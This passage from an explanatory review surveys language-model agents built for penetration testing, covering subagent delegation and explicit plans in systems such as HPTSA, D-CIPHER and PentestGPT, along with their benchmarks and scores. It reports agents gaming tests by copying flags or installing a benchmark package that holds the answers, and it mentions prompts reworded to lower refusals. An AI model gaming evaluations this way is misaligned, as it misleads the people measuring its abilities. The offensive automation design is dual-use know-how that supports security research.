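# Subagents and explicit planning in language-model agents for offensive security

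## How language-model agents attack computer systems and how they are tested

Offensive security is the practice of attacking computer systems to find out how an intruder could break in, normally with the owner's permission. Since 2023, researchers and companies have been giving parts of this work to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, by connecting them to the tools a human attacker would use and letting them operate those tools. The field has grown fast. In *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) counted 2 papers from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026.

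The simplest of these systems run one model, which chooses each step as it goes. Others let the model start subagents and give them parts of the attack, or keep a written plan across steps. Their designers mostly want to correct a single model's tendency to settle on one idea of how to get in and stay with it. The usual tests give less direct evidence of whether the newer designs fix this than one might assume from the scores.

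### The agent and its loop

An agent is a language model that calls tools and reads the results in a loop to reach a goal. The model is called the agent's backbone model. The program around it is the scaffold, which consists of the prompts, the tools, the memory and the rules for what happens next. A language model only produces text, so the scaffold has to open the web pages and run the commands that the text specifies.

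In a beginner's exercise, a practice web shop runs on an isolated machine, with a secret string on a page that only the shop's administrator should be able to open. The agent's instructions give the shop's address and the goal. The model writes a short piece of reasoning (start with the front page) and names a tool. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the page's text below the instructions and calls the model again. The page has a login form and a list of past orders, so the model reasons that the shop may not properly check who is requesting an order, and tests this. The test returns an error, which the scaffold also adds to the transcript. This cycle repeats until the agent finds the string or uses up its allowance of steps or money.

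This cycle of reasoning, acting and observing is the ReAct loop, the simplest scaffold. The loop does not require the model to keep track of ideas it has not tried yet, so they may appear only many steps back in the transcript. The transcript also keeps growing, while a model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window. Performance can drop well before the window is full. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the context window was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full.

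A scaffold can also divide the work. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts, with its own instructions and context, and that reports back when it finishes. A planner is the component that chooses the next subtask and assigns it to an executor, the model or conventional program that carries it out. An explicit plan is a record of goals and steps that is kept outside the model's passing reasoning and guides later actions. These features can occur separately, since a single agent can keep an explicit plan and a planner can use subagents while keeping hardly any record.

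### What a penetration test involves

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 13 open-source attack frameworks, reports that a thorough test costs between 2,500 and 50,000 dollars and that about 71% of projects must be finished within a week. The cost and short deadlines partly explain the interest in automation. The paper covers only black-box testing, where the tester starts with no source code or map of the system and has to learn everything by probing from outside.

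Deng and colleagues divide the work into four phases. In reconnaissance, the tester gathers information about the target. In enumeration, the tester uses this information to list running services and possible entry points. In exploitation, the tester uses a weakness to gain access. In post-exploitation, the tester gains higher privileges on the compromised machine and moves from it to others in the same network (lateral movement).

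In practice, a tester moves back and forth between these phases. Someone who has found a login page, an old file server and a staff directory can't know in advance which of them will lead anywhere. So the tester looks broadly at first, then follows one promising path in depth, and returns to the others if that path fails or turns up something, such as a password, that makes an abandoned one worth another look. Most of the work is reconnaissance. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, labelled the steps in some 1,400 attempts by agents at security exercises and found that 52% were reconnaissance and 15% were exploitation.

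Agents sometimes explore too little and sometimes too much. Deng and colleagues had two researchers sort 200 failed runs from five systems by cause. In 16%, the agent committed to one path too early and missed easier ones. In 12%, it kept exploring and never attacked. In another 18%, it failed because it forgot something, such as a password it had found earlier. These percentages are rough because assigning a run to a category takes judgement. For instance, an agent may commit too early because it has forgotten the alternatives.

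### The kinds of test

Most published results come from capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), security exercises solved by obtaining a secret string called the flag. The web shop above is one. CTFs are popular with researchers because they can be scored simply by checking whether the string matches. One frequently used set contains 104 web challenges from XBOW, a company that builds AI-powered security testing. *XBOW validation benchmarks* (Waisman, 2024) reports that the company hired several penetration-testing firms to design the challenges and gave them only a list of vulnerability classes to cover. XBOW's own system solved 85% of the challenges.

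Deng and colleagues estimate that a typical XBOW challenge takes one to three steps. Most CTF tasks run a single service in a single container. A high score is therefore evidence that an agent can recognise and exploit certain kinds of flaw but, as Peng and colleagues point out, not that it can plan a whole attack. CTF-style tests also tend to overstate what agents can do against real systems, according to He and colleagues. Every CTF task is guaranteed to have a way in, so persistence makes more sense there than against a real system, which may have no exploitable weakness.

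Tests on single machines require a more sustained attack. Platforms such as Hack The Box and VulnHub offer complete practice computers, and the agent has to start from outside and gain full control. Deng and colleagues use a set of 13 machines, each with 9 to 22 subtasks. Doing well on these tests shows that an agent can link the stages of an attack, but not whether it could use one machine to reach another, because each test involves only one.

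Testing an attack that spans several hosts requires a network. The standard small example is GOAD (Game of Active Directory), five virtual machines that imitate a company network running Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. A successful attack on GOAD chains five to ten steps across several hosts. The research project Incalmo built ten larger networks of 25 to 50 hosts each, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs its own simulated network attack. These tests are the closest in the literature to a real intrusion, but the networks are expensive to build and few in number. Because GOAD has only five hosts, the smallest possible improvement is one host, or 20 percentage points. GOAD also leaves out time pressure and the tricking of employees. Active defence may matter even more. In He and colleagues' overview, every agent scored zero on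 the tasks in PACEbench, a 2025 benchmark, that put a web firewall in front of the target.

Other tests use real vulnerabilities listed in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue and do not require a complete attack. In the one-day setting, the evaluator tells the agent what the vulnerability is, and in the zero-day setting, the agent has to find it. These tests have the advantage of using flaws that occurred in software people use. But researchers can only rebuild software they can obtain, which rules out most closed-source products. A good score in the one-day setting is also little evidence that an agent can find a flaw, only that it can exploit a known one.

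Some benchmarks test one stage of an attack at a time. PentestEval does this with 346 tasks, and He and colleagues list its mean score as 0.41, with decision-making as the weakest stage. That fits the idea that agents struggle to choose what to do next, though a test that starts each stage from a prepared position cannot show how errors carry over from one stage to another.

### Reading the scores

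Language models are partly random, so the same agent can solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Researchers often report pass at k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. If an agent has probability p of solving a task in one attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds in 40% of single attempts (p = 0.4) has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts (k = 5), which is its pass at 5. The 92% figure is relevant when an attacker can retry freely and unnoticed, and the 40% figure when the attacker gets only one chance. Comparing one system's pass at 5 with another's single-attempt rate is a mistake.

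An ablation removes one component of a system to measure how much it contributed. Deng and colleagues did the reverse, starting with a bare agent and adding components. Better tool interfaces raised the agent's XBOW score from 54% to 68% but left its GOAD result at two hosts, so they helped considerably on short tasks and had no visible effect on long ones. The order in which components are added can affect how much credit each one gets. Still, without an experiment of this kind, readers cannot tell whether a new system's high score comes from its planner or its tools.

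Another problem is data contamination, in which the test or its solution was in the model's training data, so the model may be remembering an answer. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) distinguishes this from looking the answer up during the test, and measures both. Agents using three models that are now well behind the frontier solved 14.4% of a much-reused set of CTF challenges and 6.3% of the challenges in five live contests, whose solutions were not yet online. The live challenges may have been harder, so the gap alone proves little. A second experiment, on the reused set, gives stronger evidence. Lee and colleagues told the agent to rely on its own reasoning and not on anything it already knew about the challenge, and the number of solved tasks fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. A model can't switch off its memory on request, and the instruction may also have discouraged the use of some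 legitimate knowledge, but a drop of that size is hard to explain if memory played no part.

Web search had a larger effect, raising an agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07% in tests by Lee and colleagues. In the logs, they found 71 attempts to copy a flag or use a published solution. In one attempt, the agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained all the flags. How common such cheating is depends heavily on the set-up. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found successful cases in at least 0.3% of its logs on Cybench, another CTF set.

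XBOW commissioned new challenges, so at first models could not have seen them in training. In November 2024, the company published them with a canary string, a marker that lets developers filter the files out of training data. The marker works only if developers use it, so models with later training data may have seen the challenges. Retired Hack The Box machines have the same problem because walkthroughs for them are public.

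The most direct remedy is to read the logs, as Milner and colleagues did for six recent models on 240 challenges, using language models as judges and human checks on a sample. Depending on the benchmark, only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags had a demonstrated attack behind them. The rest were not all cheating. Human reviewers examined the 127 flags that first appeared in a model's own reasoning, and concluded that the model had worked out 115 of them and recalled nine from training. Other flags turned up in the target with no visible exploit beforehand. Outright recall therefore seems fairly rare, at least in these runs, but the count of flags still overstates how often an agent carried out the attack that the challenge was meant to test.

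### The 2024 one-day study

Much of the interest in subagents and planning goes back to an experiment that used neither. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 real vulnerabilities in websites, container software and Python packages, and rebuilt each in a sandbox. Their agent, written in 91 lines of code, ran GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in a ReAct loop. It had a browser, a terminal, web search, a file editor and a code interpreter.

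Given the CVE description, the agent exploited 87% of the 15 vulnerabilities. Without it, the agent exploited only one (7%). Nine other models and two standard vulnerability scanners exploited none, even with the description. The 87% counts vulnerabilities that the agent exploited at least once in five attempts (pass at 5), while single attempts succeeded 40% of the time. If the chance of success had been the same for every vulnerability, the five-attempt rate would have been the 92% computed above, but the agent failed all five attempts on two of them. Memorization is unlikely to explain the 87%, because the agent exploited nine of the 11 vulnerabilities that became public after GPT-4's training data ended.

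Without the description, the agent still identified the right vulnerability within five attempts in a third of the cases, but it exploited only one of the five vulnerabilities it identified. So the description apparently helped the agent exploit vulnerabilities as well as find them. Surprisingly, the agent took fewer actions on average without the description (21.3, compared with 24.3), although it had far more to search. Fang and colleagues suspected that the context window was partly responsible. An average run used 347,000 tokens (word fragments) of input, mainly web pages and terminal logs, and produced 1,700 tokens of output.

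Fang and colleagues also reported that when a flaw required combining two techniques, the agent began by listing possible kinds of attack. It then typically chose one kind, tried variations of it, and did not return to the list when those failed. They attributed this to the lack of subagents and suggested that a separate planning module might also help.

That was a conjecture, based on reading logs from one model on a handful of targets. They built no version with subagents to compare. The 7% is also dated, since it comes from a 2024 model in a bare loop. But the diagnosis suggested an obvious design, in which each subagent tries one kind of attack and starts with an empty context. No subagent then needs to backtrack, because when one fails, it reports the failure and the agent above it sends out another. Some of the same researchers later built such a hierarchical team, HPTSA.

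## Delegating attacks to specialised subagents

With delegation, one subagent would test the practice web shop's login form and, if that subagent failed, another would test the list of past orders.

### What counts as delegation

Papers usually call systems that delegate "multi-agent", which is one of the four architectural types in the survey by He and colleagues. The label is too broad here, because researchers also apply it to systems whose agents never delegate work to each other. Four questions describe delegation more precisely: who decides what happens next, what the deciding agent passes to the subagent, what context the subagent starts with, and what it returns.

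In delegation, an agent decides during the attack which subagents to run, in what order and how often, based on what it has seen so far, though the designer may have fixed the list of available subagents. The agent gives each subagent an instruction, which can be loose (look for weaknesses in this shop) or tight (use this account to check whether the order page verifies who is asking). A tight instruction saves the subagent a lot of searching, but it also commits the subagent to the delegating agent's idea, which is a problem if the idea is wrong.

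The subagent normally starts with an empty context, apart from its instruction and perhaps some reference material. This leaves room for long tool outputs and removes failed approaches that the model might otherwise keep elaborating. However, the subagent also lacks any earlier findings that the instruction omits. When it finishes, returning a short summary instead of a full transcript keeps the parent agent's context window from filling quickly, but the summary may leave out an important detail, such as a password.

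A subagent chooses its own steps, while a tool follows a procedure that a programmer wrote. In both cases, the calling agent chooses which one to use and reads the output. A vulnerability scanner stops after producing a report, but a subagent with a scanner can read the report, notice that the scan skipped a page, and examine that page.

A fixed pipeline of roles also has several agents, but the designer sets their order in advance. One agent maps the site, the next picks a target, and the last attacks it. If the attack fails, the system doesn't return to mapping unless the designer built in that step.

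Running an agent several times independently raises scores without any handover between agents, and this gain is the easiest to mistake for a benefit of delegation. In *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, David and Gervais (2026) ran three copies of an agent on the same target, with no communication between them, and kept the best result. This produced a confirmed exploit of the right vulnerability 64.2% of the time, compared with 50.8% for one copy. A system that launches many subagents should therefore do somewhat better than a single agent even if its planner is useless, because it gets more tries.

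### HPTSA

HPTSA ("hierarchical planning and task-specific agents") is the best-known test of delegation in this field. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) posted the first version of the paper, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, in June 2024. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) published the revised version at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below come from the revised version. HPTSA works in the zero-day setting, where the single agent of the one-day study had exploited only one of 15 vulnerabilities.

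HPTSA has three levels. At the top, a planner explores the website and determines which kinds of vulnerability to try and on which pages. It sends instructions to a team manager, for instance to concentrate on the login page. The manager then chooses among six expert agents. Four of them each handle one class of web flaw:

- SQL injection, which makes the site's database run an attacker's commands
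- cross-site scripting, which makes the site serve an attacker's script to other visitors
- cross-site request forgery, which makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend
- server-side template injection, which makes the server run code through its page templates

The fifth expert operates ZAP, a conventional web scanner, and the sixth is a generalist for everything else.

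The experts all use the same backbone model, with no separate training for each class of flaw. Each has its own prompt, its own tools and about half a dozen documents that the researchers collected from the web, such as tutorials and textbook material. All of them have a browser, a terminal and file tools, and the SQL injection expert also has a program specialised for SQL injection. To save money, the scaffold strips images, styling and other irrelevant markup from each web page before the model reads it.

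When an expert finishes, the manager receives the results and can either run the same expert again with more detailed instructions or send a different one. The manager therefore handles the backtracking, and it never gets deep into any one attack. Zhu and colleagues kept the experts' instructions loose so that the experts could explore freely.

One of their logs records an attack on flusity-CMS, a program for managing website content that has two of the benchmark's vulnerabilities. The manager first called the cross-site scripting expert with generic instructions. That expert's first run logged in but stopped early and returned a list of ideas. Its second run reached the administration page and exploited a cross-site scripting flaw other than the catalogued one, which its third run found. The manager then called the SQL injection expert, which failed three times. Finally, it gave the request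 forgery expert a narrower task, to target the menus and actions on the administration page, and one of that expert's three runs succeeded.

Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the manager can combine information from different runs. The narrower instruction to the request forgery expert supports this interpretation, since the earlier experts had shown that the administration page was worth attention. The cross-site scripting result is more ambiguous, because the third attempt may have benefited from the first two or may have succeeded simply because the expert had another try. The nine expert runs in the log count as a single run of HPTSA, so the team's pass at 1 already includes a good deal of retrying.

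### What the team achieved

The benchmark consists of 14 real vulnerabilities in open-source web software, with severities from medium to critical. All became public between February and May 2024. The GPT-4 version tested had training data only up to December 2023, so that data is unlikely to have included them. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each vulnerability in a sandbox and included only those they could exploit by hand.

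Using GPT-4 and given no descriptions of the vulnerabilities, HPTSA exploited 42% of them at least once in five attempts (pass at 5), and 18% of single attempts succeeded (pass at 1). These rates were 2.0 and 4.3 times those of a single GPT-4 agent that also had no descriptions. A single agent given the descriptions did better than HPTSA, with 1.8 times its pass at 5.

Two conventional scanners and MetaGPT, a general-purpose multi-agent framework, exploited nothing. MetaGPT's failure suggests that having several agents is not enough. It may have failed because its structure, which Zhu and colleagues describe as linear, is closer to a fixed pipeline than to delegation, or because it was not designed for security work. The comparison cannot separate these explanations.

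An average HPTSA run cost $4.39, or about $24.40 per successful exploit at an 18% success rate. The single agent in the one-day study cost a similar amount per run ($3.52), but HPTSA's cost per success was 2.8 times higher. Zhu and colleagues put the cost of a human expert at $75, assuming an hour and a half of work at $50 an hour. The comparison is very rough because the human figure covers only the time to explore one website, whether or not the expert finds anything, and the researchers warn that their estimates do not reflect the full cost of a real attack.

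The other backbone models did no better. Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 72B, two open models, exploited nothing, at $0.30 and $1.41 per run. This was partly because they refused more often (Llama did so 31% of the time). They also frequently repeated the same incorrect approach, which the hierarchy was supposed to fix. Dividing the work seems to help only if the models in the team can recognise when an approach isn't working.

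OpenAI's o3, a later model trained to reason at length before answering, reached 36% pass at 5 and 16% pass at 1, slightly below GPT-4. It refused only 2.9% of the time after the researchers reworded the prompt, so refusals don't explain the lower scores. In 30% of its attempts, o3 copied commands from the experts' documents without adapting them to the site, and so kept requesting pages that did not exist. The documents had helped GPT-4, so a scaffold tuned around one model's weaknesses can evidently hinder another model.

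Zhu and colleagues describe two targets that the team could not exploit. In alf.io, a ticketing system, the flaw is at an address that neither the website nor the public documentation mentions, so the generalist could not find it by browsing. The other target is an administration panel with an SQL injection flaw, where the vulnerable page is hard to reach and has no visible input field to suggest an injection attack. Both are failures of exploration, which more or better experts cannot fix if no agent has found the right page. Zhu and colleagues suggest making the experts work on specific types of page and search for hard-to-reach addresses.

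### How many successes lie behind the percentages

The paper reports rates and ratios but not counts. The table below gives estimated counts, assuming five runs for each vulnerability, or 70 in all.

| Condition | Successful runs, out of 70 | Vulnerabilities exploited at least once, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with the description | – | 11 |
| HPTSA with GPT-4 | 13 | 6 |
| HPTSA with o3 | 11 | 5 |
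| HPTSA without the documents | 6 | 5 |
| HPTSA with one generic agent in place of the experts | 6 | 3 or 4 |
| Single agent without the description | 3 | 3 |
| Experts called at random, without the hierarchy | 1 | 1 |

On these counts, the single agent exploited three vulnerabilities, once each, while the team exploited six, each in about two of five attempts. The 4.3-fold gain is therefore the product of two roughly twofold gains, one in the number of vulnerabilities exploited and one in how reliably the system exploited them. Only the first is direct evidence of whether the team found ideas that the single agent missed.

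That gain rests on three vulnerabilities. If the two systems were equally good, the probability of a gap of six to three or larger, in either direction, would be about 42% by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. Counting runs instead (13 against 3) lowers the probability to about 1.5%, but this overstates the evidence because five runs on the same vulnerability are not independent. The team was probably better than the single agent, but "4.3 times" is not a reliable estimate of how much better.

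The revision history supports the same conclusion. In the 2024 version, Fang and colleagues reported a pass at 5 of 53% and a pass at 1 of 33.3% on 15 vulnerabilities (their table lists only 14), which were 2.7 and 4.5 times the single agent's scores. The published version replaced two of the listed targets and gave the SQL injection expert the specialised tool it had lacked, yet the pass at 1 fell by almost half.

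The team may also be well matched to the benchmark. Going by the paper's short descriptions, nine of the 14 vulnerabilities belong to a class that has its own expert, and so do all three successes that Zhu and colleagues describe in detail. The researchers also tailored the prompts to each target, for instance by supplying a user account. This is reasonable, since a real tester may well have an account, but it gave the agents some help from the start.

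The researchers graded the runs by reading the logs, and their code and prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot check the decisions. This matters in cases like the flusity-CMS log, where one run exploited a real flaw other than the catalogued one and a grader has to decide whether that counts.

Many of the same researchers later tested teams of agents with automatic grading. In *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 critical web vulnerabilities and wrote programs that check whether an agent has achieved any of eight goals, such as reading protected data or logging in as the administrator. When the agents were told what the vulnerability was, the best team exploited 13% (five vulnerabilities) in five attempts, while a single agent built for the Cybench exercises exploited 2.5% (one). The team's advantage agrees with the HPTSA result, but Zhu and colleagues partly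 credit the team's tools, so again the team structure is not the only explanation. The team's success rate was far below HPTSA's 42%, even though the agents had more information. The targets may have been harder, or the grading stricter. An audit also found faults in the original evaluation, so a later paper, *CyberEvolver* (2026), uses a revised version of the benchmark.

GPT-4 and o3 are now old models, so the absolute success rates are mostly of historical interest. The study's ablations are more useful because they test what the structure contributes.

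### The experts and the choice between them

Zhu and colleagues ran three ablations. Replacing the specialised experts with one generic security agent cut the pass at 1 by a factor of 2.1 and the pass at 5 by 50%. Removing the documents also cut the pass at 1 by a factor of 2.1, but cut the pass at 5 by only 20%. Keeping the experts but removing the hierarchy, so that the system called experts at random, cut the pass at 1 by a factor of 13 and the pass at 5 by a factor of 6.

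The random condition corresponds to about one success in 70 runs, compared with three for the plain single agent, but this difference is too small to mean much. A team with a hierarchy and no specialists did much better, keeping about six of the full team's 13 successes, while specialists with no hierarchy kept one. Choosing which agent to send, and where, apparently mattered more than having specialists.

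A simple explanation is that random selection often picks the wrong expert. An SQL injection expert spends its run looking for SQL injection, whatever the site's actual flaw. If the random condition called one of six experts per run, it would pick the right one about a sixth of the time, and 13 successes would fall to about two even if the experts were as good as before. The paper does not report how many experts each random run could call, but the manager made nine calls in the flusity-CMS log. So the ablation may have removed most of the retries as well as the choice of expert, and it certainly removed the planner's exploration of the site.

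The experiment that would settle this is missing. It would compare HPTSA with a simple program that calls all six experts in turn, several times each, with no planner or manager. If the program did as well at a similar cost, the benefit would come from trying every expert rather than from the manager's decisions. The flusity-CMS log is consistent with this explanation, since the manager called three experts one after another, three times each. Only its narrower instruction to the request forgery expert goes beyond what such a program could do.

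The size of the effects is also uncertain. In the 2024 version, removing either the experts or the documents cut pass at 1 by a factor of 4, about twice the factor in the published version. The random condition appears only in the published version, so it has no earlier estimate.

### D-CIPHER

D-CIPHER, from a group mainly at New York University, delegates subtasks to executors that do not specialise in particular classes of attack. The executors differ only in their instructions and some tips for the task's category. Udeshi, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested the system on capture-the-flag tasks. Its planner explores the task for a few turns, makes a plan and hands over one subtask at a time. The scaffold then pauses the planner and starts an executor with a new conversation history. The executor sees the task description and its instruction, but only those details of earlier executors'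 work that the planner chooses to include. When it finishes, it returns a summary, and the planner revises the plan.

The planner can run commands to explore, but it has no tools for creating files or taking programs apart, because the designers wanted to keep it from trying to solve the task itself. Only the planner can submit a flag or give up. All the agents share a budget of $3 per attempt. To keep its context from filling up, an executor sees only its last five actions and their results in full, along with its own earlier reasoning.

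D-CIPHER has a third agent, the auto-prompter, which looks at the task first and writes the planner's opening instructions. It runs once, at a point the designers fixed, so it is a pipeline stage in a system that otherwise works by delegation.

The main ablations used NYU CTF Bench, a set of 200 tasks:

| Version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier single-agent baseline | 13.0% | 6.0% |
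| Auto-prompter and one executor, no planner | 14.0% | 9.0% |
| Full D-CIPHER | 19.0% | 10.5% |
| Planner and executors, no auto-prompter | 22.0% | 9.5% |

With Sonnet, adding the planner raised the score by five percentage points, or ten tasks, and accounted for nearly all of the improvement over the baseline. With GPT-4o, it added only three tasks, and most of the improvement came from something else, perhaps the auto-prompter or the revised prompts. GPT-4o also solved three fewer tasks when Udeshi and colleagues lowered its temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, from 1.0 to 0.95. They interpret this as a sign that creativity helps, but it could equally be chance variation, in which case the planner's three-task gain could be too.

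Removing the planner did not lower scores in every category of task, although Udeshi and colleagues describe the loss as consistent across all of them. Sonnet's score on web tasks stayed the same, and GPT-4o's score on miscellaneous tasks rose. The single executor may also have been at a disadvantage if it kept the limit of five recent actions. That limit suits a short subtask, but it would have left the executor to solve a whole task with very little memory of its tool results.

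The auto-prompter result is more informative about fixation. Removing the auto-prompter raised Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 22.0%. The gain came from binary exploitation, where the agent attacks a compiled program. Its score there rose from 12.8% to 28.2%. Udeshi and colleagues examined five tasks that D-CIPHER solved only without the auto-prompter. In one, a piece of encoded text misled the auto-prompter, and the planner and executors then concentrated on the wrong variables. Starting with an empty context did not protect them, because the mistake was in their instructions. On Cybench, however, removing the auto-prompter lowered the score slightly, from 22.5% to 20.0%, and on the Hack The Box tasks it made no difference.

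Relying on summaries can also make executors repeat work. In a cryptography task that D-CIPHER failed with GPT-4o, the planner delegated without first looking at the files. Each new executor had to re-examine them, and errors eventually appeared. EnIGMA, a single-agent system with better file-handling tools, solved the task by writing one script and refining it over several rounds. D-CIPHER did better on a reverse-engineering task with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its planner passed findings from one executor to the next until the last one obtained the flag, while EnIGMA mostly guessed. These two hand-picked examples suggest, but don't establish, that delegation suits work that divides into separate pieces of analysis and hurts when the task is to keep improving one piece of code. Single agents remain competitive more generally, with three ranking among the top six of the 13 frameworks that Peng and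 colleagues compared.

Udeshi and colleagues counted a task as solved by D-CIPHER if the correct flag appeared anywhere in the conversations, even if the executor that found it never passed it on to the planner. This is a fair way to measure whether the system can find flags, but the published scores also count as successes any runs in which the system found the flag and then lost it in a summary, which is a failure specific to delegation.

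Pairing a strong planner with weaker executors to save money lowered the solve rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with executors running the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 13.0% of the tasks, down from 19.0% and no better than the old single-agent baseline. GPT-4o fell from 10.5% to 6.5% when its executors ran a smaller model. Good direction achieved little with weaker executors, much as the competent experts in HPTSA's random condition had achieved almost nothing without direction.

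## Explicit plans: task lists, task trees and guided search

HPTSA and D-CIPHER both combine planning with delegation, so their results don't isolate the effect of planning. A single agent can also keep an explicit plan, which makes it possible to test planning without delegation. These plans range in structure from a few lines that a model writes once to a search tree in which a formula picks the next branch.

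### What makes a plan explicit

An agent in a plain ReAct loop often mentions its next steps. For example, before testing the practice web shop's login form, the model may write that it will check the list of past orders afterwards. But the scaffold does nothing with that remark. Peng and colleagues call the plan in such systems implicit, because it exists only in the growing transcript.

An explicit plan would contain an entry such as "list of past orders: not yet tested". The scaffold shows this entry to the model again before each decision, so it stays visible even after forty failures at the login form. One test for an explicit plan is whether the agent could still see which ideas it has yet to try if all of the model's past reasoning were deleted.

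An agent may have the record and still use it badly, for example by reading the entry and carrying on with the login form anyway. Designs therefore also differ in how much they leave to the model. At one extreme, the model writes the plan, updates it and decides whether to follow it. At the other, a program stores the plan and chooses the next entry, and the model only supplies estimates and carries out the steps. Moving decisions from the model to the program helps only if the program's rules are better than the model's judgement, which is not obvious in advance.

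### A single planning step

The simplest design adds one planning step to an ordinary loop. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at Palisade Research tested it in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level exercises. They used 85 of the 100 tasks, leaving out those their agents could not attempt fairly, such as tasks that needed an unavailable internet resource. GPT-4o reasoned and acted for up to 30 turns, and OpenAI's o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model, wrote a plan before turn 12. An earlier design planned at the start, and the researchers found that planning again mid-session helped, presumably because the task descriptions are cryptic and the agent knows more once it has explored.

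With the plan, the agent solved 81 of the 85 tasks in up to five attempts each, compared with 78 without it. When GPT-4o, the model already doing the work, wrote the plan instead of o1-preview, the agent solved 79. These differences are small. Even if the agent with the plan solved every task it had solved without one, plus three more, three changes in the same direction would occur by chance a quarter of the time. Other details of the scaffold mattered as much or more. Cutting the limit from 30 turns to 10 reduced the number of solved tasks by four, and going back to an older way of reading the model's commands reduced it by eight.

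The experiment was also a weak test of planning because the tasks were too easy. The plain loop solved all but seven, often in just one or two turns. Planning should matter most when an attack has many steps and several plausible starting points.

Turtayev and colleagues also tried Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of action side by side. At each step, the model proposed five actions, the scaffold tried each from the same starting state, and an evaluator kept the two most promising. This did no better than the loop with one planning step, and giving the ReAct agent more attempts worked better. The method has to reset the environment and replay every earlier command for each candidate action, which is possible in a container on a researcher's machine but not against a live system.

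### Task lists and fixed phases

A plan that nobody revises soon goes out of date, so most later systems update theirs as results come in. *AutoPentest*, which ran GPT-4o against three Hack The Box machines, uses a plain task list. A planner writes the tasks, and a supervisor chooses a specialised worker for each one. According to *AutoPentest* (2025), the instructions also call for a different approach or task when a worker has been in trouble for a long time. This addresses fixation directly, but the instructions don't define "a long time", so a model still has to notice the lack of progress. In long runs, the system kept repeating tasks.

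Some scaffolds enforce an order of phases instead. AutoPT moves between five states (scanning, selecting, reconnaissance, exploitation and checking), and the result of each step determines whether it goes forward or back. Such rules prevent an agent from scanning forever, but they give little guidance on which of several ideas to try within a phase. Peng and colleagues point out that linear plans also rely on steady progress, which real tests often lack. A list can record that the login form comes before the order page, but it has no natural way to record that the agent has three different ideas for attacks from the login form and that two have failed.

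### PentestGPT's task tree

A tree can record this, because each item can branch into alternatives. The best-known example is *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a system that advises a human tester, who carries out the steps. The researchers first tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard without this system. Professional testers followed the models' suggestions exactly on 13 practice machines and reported the results back. The models strongly tended to pursue the most recent task in depth, and rarely moved to a new target until they had exhausted the current one. They failed most often because they lost track of earlier results.

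The PentestGPT tree has the whole test at its root. Every other item has exactly one parent and any number of children, along with attributes such as its status. The scaffold stores the tree as indented text, which a language model can read directly. For the web shop, part of it might look like this:

- Map the shop (completed)
- Test the login form (ongoing)
  - Try common passwords (failed)
  - Compare error messages (to do)
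- Test the list of past orders (to do)

After each result, one model session updates the tree. A check then confirms that only the lowest-level items have changed, because one action should affect only its own subtask. If the model has altered anything higher up, for example by inventing or losing a branch, it has to redo the update. The same session then chooses the open subtask it judges most likely to lead to success. A second session, which starts afresh for every subtask, turns the chosen subtask into exact instructions for the tester. A third condenses long tool outputs. These sessions are not subagents in the sense used above, because they neither operate tools nor choose their own steps.

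PentestGPT, running on GPT-4, broke into eight of the 13 machines, compared with five for GPT-4 in an ordinary conversation. It also completed 58.6% more subtasks. The attack on one machine required using its file server and website together. GPT-4 on its own found the weakness in the file server but never connected it to the website. PentestGPT alternated between the two and found that they held the same files.

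In the ablation, the system without the session that maintains the tree completed only 53.6% as many subtasks as the full version, fewer than GPT-4 with no scaffold. Losing the tree cannot be the only cause, since plain GPT-4 has no tree either. Deng and colleagues explain that, without the tree session, the detailed instructions from the second session cluttered the main conversation. A version that kept the tree but removed the second session did only slightly better than plain GPT-4. So the tree seems to have helped mainly because it let the system keep the details of each step out of the conversation that held the overview.

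The tree also left the model to make the central judgement about which approach to try next. It recorded which approaches had failed, but not how many steps the others might need or how strong the evidence for them was. Like the models used on their own, and unlike human experts, PentestGPT still recommended guessing passwords before looking for vulnerabilities.

### How PentestGPT v2 measures difficulty

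In 2026, some of the same researchers presented a successor, PentestGPT v2, which operates its tools itself. Deng and colleagues argue that agents lack a running estimate of how much work a path still needs, so they have no basis for deciding when to leave it. Their system attaches a difficulty score to every branch of the attack tree. A program maintains the tree, so the model cannot corrupt it by rewriting it badly.

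The paper describes v2 as a single agent, which makes it a test of planning without delegation. However, *MazeRunner* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists v2 as having dynamic subagents, and *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) describes a newer, autonomous PentestGPT that makes separate supervisor and executor calls. The software may have changed since the paper, so the paper's results apply to the design it describes but not necessarily to the current program.

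The score is called the Task Difficulty Index (TDI):

TDI = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

All four terms lie between 0 and 1, and a higher index means a harder branch.

- H, the horizon, is the model's estimate of how many steps remain, rescaled so that the shortest open branch gets 0 and the longest gets 1.
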